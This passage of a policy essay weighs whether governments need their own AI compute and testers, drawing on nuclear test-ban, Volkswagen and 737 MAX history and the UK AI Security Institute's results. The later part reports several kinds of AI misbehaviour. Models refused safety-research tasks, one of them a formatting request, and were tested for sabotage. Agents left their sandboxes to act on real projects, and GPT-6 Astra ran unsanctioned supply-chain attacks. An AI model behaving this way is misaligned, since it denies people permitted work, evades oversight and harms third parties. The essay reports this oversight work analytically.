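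With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58%. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some versions, mainly those that were already easier to crack. One white-box tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut the success rate to about 22%.

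These results weaken the stronger claims for white-box auditing, at least for finding hidden habits with current tools. They were partly due to the investigator, a fairly small model that sometimes failed to use or interpret helpful evidence. A skilled person might find more with the same tools.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests one reason why black-box methods do well. In its experiments, black-box investigators mostly succeeded when the model mentioned its bias in the reasoning it wrote before answering (a correlation of 0.79). An official who wants to know why a model behaves oddly should therefore ask the company for that reasoning in full, which is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

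How the developer trained the model also matters. In the AuditBench experiments, habits the model learned from documents about itself were much easier to find than habits it learned from examples of the behaviour. The researchers had to do the training themselves to discover this, but they fine-tuned an existing 70-billion-parameter model, which takes far less compute than building one from scratch.

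### Is the company telling the truth about its training?

Testing a finished model does little to show how much compute was used to train it, and estimates from public information can be far off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the company's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If a law applied above a threshold inside that range, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether it covered the model.

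The remedy is outside-the-box access backed by law. With the company's records, an official can do a simple check:

*training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved*

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is a good example. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as the later H100, so it can do about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP over 95 days. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a believable 30% of that maximum. If a company claimed 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the same chips and dates, its chips would have needed to run at nearly 90% of peak speed, and anyone who had trained a large model would be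 suspicious.

An official needs some experience to know which percentages are believable, although a consultant or a former company engineer could quickly tell her. She mostly needs the records. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that seemed to have given outside evaluators more than a broad description of its training data, such as the topics it had excluded. Without a legal power to see more, a government with its own supercomputer would know no more about the data behind a company's model than a government without one.

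### What would a rule cost, and could a national supercomputer find out?

Officials can easily estimate some costs of a rule from outside the company. If a ministry wants outside testers to have 20 business days with every new model, the company may have to delay its release and will have to take some staff away from their usual work to supervise the testers. Officials can ask the company to estimate the costs of the delay and the staff time, then negotiate over those estimates. They can also see that they shouldn't lightly order a company to repeat a training run, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million.

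Predicting how a rule would affect the model is harder. Suppose the ministry wants developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data. A company might object that this would make its model worse at ordinary medicine. The ministry could test that claim with the pair of training runs described under level 5, but the result would apply most directly to mid-sized models. It could be misleading for larger ones, since the effect of a change can depend on model size. Instruction tuning, discussed in the previous section, made small models worse and large ones better.

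So it matters how large a model a government could train. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The calculation needs two assumptions about speed:

1. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The whole machine could then do about 5.4 × 10^18.
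2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, a fairly good figure, the machine does about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
4. A GPT-4-scale run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 106 days.
5. Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take a little over seven years.

At the 30% that the leaked GPT-4 figures imply, the GPT-4-scale run would take 142 days and the Grok 4 run nearly ten years. Speeds also fluctuate. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the speed of large runs on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer with the same type of chip, varied noticeably even when the researchers had the whole machine to themselves. They suspected network congestion or the file system.

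The calculation also assumes that nobody else is using Isambard-AI. Its current users, who include heart researchers and people who look for signs of sickness in cattle, would have to wait three and a half months while the government trained a model comparable to one from 2023.

"Training compute" also normally covers only the final run and leaves out the experiments that come before it, according to Epoch AI. Switzerland's public language model gives an idea of how large those experiments can be. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million chip-hours for the main training runs that the team logged, while the whole project had an allocation of 9 million.

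The University of Bristol advertises "over 21 exaflops of AI performance", or 21 × 10^18 operations a second, which is about four times the peak figure in step 1. It doesn't give the number format, but the higher figure probably assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity, each of which can roughly double a chip's speed. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones because they are less precise. Sparsity lets Nvidia's chips skip multiplications by zero, but it works only if half of the weights are zero in a set pattern. "Dense" figures exclude this speedup. Few training runs can use sparsity, although some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers. A minister who took the headline figure at face value would expect a GPT-4-scale run to finish in 28 days. For traditional scientific computing, which needs much more precise numbers, the university gives about 200 petaflops, roughly a hundredth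 of the headline figure.

Isambard-AI is also falling further behind the companies. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, about 70 times Isambard-AI's pace, using 16-bit numbers as in the estimates here. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch's count, so a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would be far behind the frontier by the time Isambard-AI finished it.

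Governments can readily train mid-sized models, however, and Switzerland has done so. *Apertus* (2025) presents a family of language models trained on Alps, which has 10,752 GH200 chips, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the engineering work. The first version used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which implies about 9 million chip-hours, or 68 days on the whole of Isambard-AI. The virology experiment could use much smaller models. It would give the ministry a measured figure to compare with the company's claim, and the company would then have to explain why its larger models are different.

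### How far can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so officials who can't examine the internals of closed models can still study models close to the frontier.

Running a very large model can take only a small part of a supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes up one byte. Each of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes (groups of four chips) has around 864 gigabytes of memory, so a few nodes could hold the model, though running it for many users at once would take more.

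On its own machines, a government can use open-weight models to practise every white-box technique that companies have so far not allowed on their closed ones. Studies by Che, Taylor and Sheshadri and their respective colleagues all used versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. A government can also test its tools on models with known faults. Some of the work carries over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with full access to open models and then tried on the closed ones.

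Officials can also use the four-month gap as a rough forecast. If testers find in March that a closed model can do something dangerous, officials should plan for a downloadable model that can do it by about July, with safeguards that any competent user can remove. The gap is an estimate for general capability, so a particular skill such as hacking could arrive sooner or later.

Officials can't use an open-weight model to find out whether a particular company's safeguards work, because the filters run on the company's servers and aren't part of any download. They also can't learn what training data the company used, or whether its newest model has developed a behavior that rivals' models lack. New dangers are most likely to appear first in the most capable model, and Epoch estimates that it has no open equivalent for about four months. If a minister has 30 days to decide whether to object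 to a release, her staff need access to the model being released, and only the company can provide it.

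## What does the record in other technical fields show?

Governments had to make rules about other technologies before AI that people outside government understood better. In nuclear testing, missile defence, car emissions and aircraft safety, officials had to decide whether to acquire hands-on knowledge, borrow it or do without.

### Nuclear test-ban talks

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans would not sign unless they could detect cheating. Scientists thought they could detect tests in the air or the sea. But they could detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. So which tests a ban could cover depended on how small an explosion scientists could distinguish from an earthquake using a network of seismographs.

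Hardly anyone had evidence on how far away an underground nuclear test could be detected. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), on monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. This was Rainier, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected it only up to 400 km away. Scientists who knew better protested, and the AEC changed the figure to 3,700 km. The new figure came from a single recording in Alaska, which also showed many other signals of about the same size that day.

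Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, called first motion. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts agreed that 160 to 170 land stations could identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

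In October the Americans set off more underground explosions, in a series called Hardtack II. The signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led them to expect, and first motion was harder to read. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting of senior officials in Washington on 30 December. They learned that a group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kt really applied to about 20 kt, and they decided to reopen the question with the Soviets.

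The AEC had a stake in the answer. In a paper for the same meeting, it favoured banning atmospheric tests first and leaving underground tests for later. Its chairman, John McCone, worried about the effect of long negotiations on his testing programme.

RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, produced a finding that hurt the case for the ban even more. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, physicists there followed up a suggestion from Edward Teller, a weapons designer who opposed a ban, and calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Teller had an obvious motive to find such a problem, but one of the two physicists who defended the theory to the Soviets was Hans Bethe, an outspoken supporter of arms control. The Soviets eventually admitted the theory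 was valid, though they said nobody had proved it would work in practice. American experiments with chemical explosives later supported it but found a smaller reduction.

In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere and the ocean. In 1960 the Americans offered to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 as well, but the 1963 treaty left underground tests out. Doubts about detecting them by seismology were a major reason, along with a dispute over inspections and opposition in Congress.

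The doubts were greatly exaggerated. In 1959 Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero. Part of the error came from the formula that converts an explosion's yield, *Y*, in kilotons, into seismic magnitude, *m*. The table shows how much the formula matters for the threshold the Americans proposed.

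| Formula | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | American estimate around 1959 | 19 kt |
| *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | Nevada test site, reported in 1981 | about 10 kt |
| *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | Main Soviet test site, reported in 1992 | 2.5 kt |

A bomb of a given size produces stronger signals on distant seismographs when it is fired at the Soviet site than in Nevada, because of the rock around it and the rock the waves travel through. The American proposal would therefore have been far stricter on the Soviets than the Americans thought. The Soviets had some evidence of this. In March 1960 they fired 660 tons of TNT underground and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear test under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, one of the RAND physicists, refused to believe them because they had given no details to confirm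 it. The Americans got their own first clear sign in December 1961, when a 3 kt explosion in New Mexico salt produced stronger signals than a 5 kt explosion had in Nevada.

Skill with the data didn't settle the argument either. At a meeting in late 1959, both delegations worked from the same American recordings. The Soviets threw out readings they considered unreliable, and the Americans kept them all. The Americans concluded that a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets said 4.2. The later Nevada formula gives 3.92, almost halfway between the two. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year above their estimate, and the Soviets expected 3,000 above theirs. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea.

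Years of publicly funded measurement helped. The US government had been spending about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology, and Barth says the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money paid for deeper instruments, better filtering and a worldwide network of about 125 stations. By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75. They had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and soon came down to 8 to 10. The Soviets would accept only 2 or 3. Better measurement moved the American position a long way, but the two sides still failed to agree.

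In a later negotiation, the weapons laboratories helped to get a treaty ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kt, but they disagreed about how to verify it. Specialists from both countries' laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The following year, each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions on site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, which determines the yield from how fast the blast crushes a buried cable. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

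This answered the sort of objection Latter had made in 1960, because each side no longer had to take the other's word. The experiment proved somewhat less than Washington claimed. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) declared CORRTEX a success on the day of the second explosion. The laboratories also had less to lose than in 1958, because the treaty let them continue testing bombs about ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

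### Analysts without a laboratory

Members of Congress voted on weapons, energy and space programmes that government agencies proposed, and most of the experts who testified worked for those agencies. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees were relying on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Officials who must judge a new AI model from its developer's safety report are in much the same position.

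In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its own source of advice. The law barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains. But it required federal agencies to provide data and technical help on request, and it allowed the office's board of senators and representatives to issue subpoenas.

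A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. The staff then brought in contractors and panels of outside experts, sent drafts out for review, and set out options without recommending one. By 1995 the office had 143 permanent staff and cost about $21 million a year, or $33 million in 2019 dollars, which is more than three times what CAISI gets in 2026 to test AI models. The office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents over its lifetime.

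Its best-known dispute was over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the office published a study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. He concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, questioned the study's technical accuracy. The office's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defence from the start.

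The United States never built the shield, so Carter seems to have judged well, even without a laser or a test range. Much of the question was physics and arithmetic that an outsider could check. But the office had no measurements of its own to show its critics. It could only bring in more experts, whom the critics could also doubt. The dispute became part of the Republican case that the office was biased.

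Both supporters and critics of the US Office of Technology Assessment found it slow, because a full study could take 18 months or more. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress, looking for budget cuts, said that other bodies did the same work. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that an attempt to save the office failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45. The office closed that September.

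After closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, Congress briefly made more use of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It then gradually turned to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), starting with a $500,000 pilot. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA's 750 documents include many short papers, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but at less than one assessment a year, the GAO replaced only a small part of the OTA's work. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, roughly the size of the OTA's former permanent staff.

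### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The OTA's analysts could not run tests, whereas the engineers who exposed Volkswagen could do little besides run tests, because they had no power to demand anything from the company.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to prove that modern diesels were clean, according to Fortune (2015). American limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful component of exhaust gas, were tighter than European ones, and diesel cars passed them. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University that could measure exhaust with equipment that fit in a car boot. The team had five members and the study cost $50,000 (Morgan, 2015, *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*).

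Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on roads in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

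These numbers alone might have meant that the portable equipment was faulty. The team had good evidence against this, partly by luck. They had planned to work around West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California because diesel cars were easier to find there. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, had a laboratory nearby, where two of the three cars went through its standard test on rollers. Claims Journal (2015) quotes the team's leader, Daniel Carder, as saying that the cars performed there just as the engineers would have imagined. The road results differed because Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while it ran, which regulators relying on that test had failed to notice for seven years.

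It took almost 16 months to get from the study to a confession. CAFEE (2019), a presentation from the university centre that did the work, gives the dates:

- 15 May 2014: the team submits its final report to the ICCT.
- December 2014: Volkswagen announces a voluntary recall.
- 3 September 2015: Volkswagen engineers admit to the California regulator that they used a "defeat device".
- 18 September 2015: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California regulator formally notify the company that it has violated the Clean Air Act.

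The regulators investigated and confirmed the discrepancy, and the EPA said the recall had brought little improvement. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. Without approval, the company could not sell the cars in the United States. A university team could have published the same finding every year without having that effect, because it had no power to block sales.

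The $50,000 also understates the cost of such a discovery. It doesn't include earlier spending on California's laboratory or on the years in which the university centre learned to use portable equipment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before any airline can fly it, a power that AI regulators mostly lack. But the FAA has long let manufacturers do much of the certification work, through employees who act on the agency's behalf. The agency could never have employed enough engineers to check every part, and Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft best.

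The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

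The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and regulators in nine other jurisdictions, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, and was too little involved in the work on it, to assess independently what Boeing proposed. It wanted the agency to have enough specialists to make its own judgements about new or unusual systems.

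After a longer investigation by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing had withheld information from the FAA, including a simulator session in which its own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. More FAA engineers would have helped with this only if they had known to run the same test, or if Boeing had been required to show them the result.

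A shortage of expertise explains only part of the FAA's failure. Five weeks after the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

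Besides the deaths, the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than the salaries of a few dozen engineers (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee says that some of the law's content came from whistleblowers, including people with engineering experience at Boeing and technical experience at the FAA.

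### Detecting, confirming and acting

Together the cases suggest that a government has to do three jobs, and that different bodies can do them.

Detecting a problem can be cheap, and outsiders can do it if they can obtain the product and have experience with the right instruments, as the West Virginia engineers did. Nobody outside Boeing could have tested MCAS in the same way before the aircraft entered service, and the people who had seen it go wrong in a simulator worked for the company. The value of outside detection therefore depends heavily on access, and outsiders face much the same limit with an AI model before its release.

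The government's own technical capacity mattered most in confirming a problem. Volkswagen could not dismiss California's laboratory as easily as a small group of academics. The United States softened its demand for inspections only after its own monitoring network had produced better data. The OTA had no comparable capacity, and its argument with Los Alamos ended as a dispute about who was biased. But California tested cars without building them, and an instrument that measures another country's bomb costs much less than a bomb. The AI equivalent is closer to testing companies' models than to training rival ones.

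The test-ban talks are the best evidence for the stronger claim, that a government must operate the technology at full scale. Before Hardtack II, experts had been extrapolating from a single explosion, and analysis alone could not have shown them how far off they were. Yet the Americans with the most explosions to study then overestimated the difficulty of detection for years, and many of them worked for institutions that wanted to continue testing. A government laboratory can have a stake in the answer just as a company can. Part of the remedy in 1959 was that Bethe, who understood the physics equally well and wanted a ban, could check the work of people who did not want one.

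Acting on a problem takes legal power and someone willing to use it. California and the EPA had both. The FAA had the power, and after the first crash its own staff gave it a frightening estimate. It still didn't ground the aircraft, and extra expertise would not have fixed that.

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. People don't write long reports about the many systems that manufacturers certified without trouble. So the cases can show how a government comes to need its own experts, but not how often it does.

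These cases differ most from AI in speed. Seismologists had most of the 1960s to improve their methods, and the physics of earthquakes didn't change in that time. California's regulators could spend over a year on Volkswagen because the same cars were still on the road. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones by four months, so if officials took 16 months to confirm a dangerous ability in a new closed model, people would have been able to download a similar model for about a year. A body that worked at the OTA's usual pace would be reviewing models that companies had already replaced.

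Ownership is different too. The American government owned its nuclear weapons and could order a test when it wanted more data, but it can't order a company to train another frontier model so that officials can watch. The West Virginia team could find diesel cars in California and drive them anywhere without telling Volkswagen. By contrast, the company that runs a closed AI model can see testers' questions, change the model from one day to the next or withdraw access. The car testers also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, and no equivalent limit exists for how dangerous a language model may be.

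## What has the UK gained from testing models inside government?

Britain offers the best evidence from the field of AI. The government announced its Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and has employed its own model testers since then. It has also paid for a large AI supercomputer. If hands-on experience inside government improves policy, the improvement should be visible in Britain by now.

### From a taskforce to an institute

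ChatGPT had surprised ministers, and they did not want the next advance to do the same. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), argued that responsible action on AI requires governments "to develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". Companies did most testing of advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. DSIT also thought that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. For instance, to judge whether a model has given correct advice about a weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer.

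These are good reasons to employ testers with security clearances, but they don't require the government to train models.

DSIT gave the institute very little power. It would not regulate anyone, declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its testers would depend on access that companies had promised voluntarily.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises ministers for setting it up without legislation and changing its mandate twice in 15 months. The paper also objects that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. A future minister could presumably close the institute without legislation too.

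AISI had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. By June 2026, it listed over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026. That is almost two years of AISI's existing budget.

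AISI has had less continuity in its leadership. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior post in DSIT in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, and by September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* points out that this divides her attention, but it also gives the testers a direct route to the prime minister.

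### A supercomputer that arrived after the testing began

DSIT promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's publicly funded AI supercomputers. The main one is Isambard-AI, in Bristol. Its first part was working by about May 2024, and the full machine opened to users in August 2025. The University of Bristol says machines of this size usually take three to five years, so by public-sector standards Isambard-AI was not the slow project that Clark had warned of.

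AISI was able to test leading closed models without a supercomputer the size of Isambard-AI. It had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, before any of the machine was running. In November and December that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, when early users were only trying out the first part of Isambard-AI.

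The government has since committed over £1 billion to raising the AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, according to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops figure uses the same flattering measure. A second AIRR machine, Zenith, is already running in Cambridge, and *Placing the Control Plane* (2026) acknowledges its use.

In the same document, DSIT expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, compared with the twentyfold increase in Britain's public compute. If both figures are taken literally, Britain's public machines would be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than they are now. They are already small by that standard. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a single frontier training cluster at 25 to 35 times that.

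The roadmap guarantees AISI dedicated capacity for evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and analysing risks, but doesn't specify how much. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the value of whole national programmes, which AISI shares with university researchers and start-ups.

### Which work runs on which machines?

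When AISI tests a closed model, the model itself runs on machines that the developer controls, whatever Britain builds in Bristol.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four closed models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They don't mention Isambard-AI. Their results depended on the uneven access that companies gave them. They could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote before answering, but not GPT-5's. They never saw GPT-5 mention that it might be in a test, but this is weak evidence because it would most likely have said so in the reasoning they couldn't read.

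Government chips are useful for work on open-weight models, such as the Llama versions that AISI's testers retrained in their sandbagging contest. In October 2026 AISI also assessed whether open-weight protein models are safer when dangerous data is left out of their training. It found the method effective and selective, but warned that fine-tuning might undo it. A minister could use this result, which resembles that of the virology experiment described earlier, when a developer claims that filtering its data solves the problem.

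AISI also gives outsiders time on Isambard-AI. Geodesic Research, a non-profit, used it for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) and says AISI's support alone made the work possible. But the researchers also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade the results.

AISI's research summaries do not list the machine used for each project, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work needed Isambard-AI.

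### What did the testers find about hacking?

AISI's best-known results concern cyber attacks. It tests models with a set of 95 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

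A model that passes separate tasks may still be unable to carry out an attack from start to finish, so AISI also built simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to break through. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions reported that a newer version of Mythos had managed 6 of 10 by May, but it could not open AISI's page to confirm the figure.

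With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos would beat the older one by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance, even if the two were equally good. The change from no models finishing to two is better evidence of progress, and it is easier to explain to a minister than a pass rate.

AISI also measured how long such abilities take to become available to everyone. In July 2026 it reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Officials planning specifically for hacking can use AISI's figures alongside Epoch AI's general estimate.

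AISI collected its first two years of results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report found that leading models could complete cyber tasks that normally require a professional with over ten years of experience.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The case study by Souly and colleagues shows how much of the work depends on practical skill. AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, and a model might secretly do poor work on AI safety research. The testers told each model that it was working inside an AI company, then gave it tasks with chances to underperform on purpose, such as preparing training data to reduce another model's drive for self-preservation. A second AI model played the user and simulated the computer's responses.

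The testers started from free software that often produced fake-looking scenarios. This was a serious problem because a model may behave better than usual when a scenario looks like a test. So they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company, and copied the assistant's tools and behaviour. To check the copy, they mixed its output with records of colleagues using the real Claude Code and had models try to tell them apart. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

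The testers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small number of cases, and all that people reviewed were false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help one tester format text for the study.

Souly and colleagues describe this as only initial evidence. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, partly because the stakes were so high. A model that sabotages only when it is sure it won't be caught would have passed.

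### AISI's own accident

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises using AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves. It had not set out to look for unsanctioned action, but it later found 19 instances of agents taking such action on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to the AISI technical paper that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on a software-sharing site and tried to influence a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

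The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 2 of the 19 instances. The company says AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Both choices make a test more realistic, but together they made an escape more likely.

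AISI should have been unusually well prepared for this incident. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of sealed environments. In April an agent it had placed in one identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its operators was. But AISI did not watch the July tests closely enough, and it said afterwards that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It has since tightened internet access, and IT Brief UK reports that it is adding real-time monitoring and designing tests that stay contained even when a model tries to get past the limits.

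A government that tests dangerous models therefore takes on some of the risk, and it learns first-hand how such accidents happen. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already had similar accidents, and a ministry could have learned much the same lesson just by reading their reports.

### An independent check on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the accompanying document, OpenAI said Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

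AISI had tested Astra before its release and got a less reassuring result. On 28 September it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

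Both results can be true, because OpenAI simulated everyday programming while AISI set a hacking exercise with the cyber filters off. A model can behave better in ordinary work and worse when asked to attack something. An official who had read only OpenAI's summary would have believed that the new model was simply better at respecting limits. Of AISI's published results, this is the best example of what analysis alone can miss. Finding it required an early copy of the model and people who thought to run that test.

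### What changed because of the tests?

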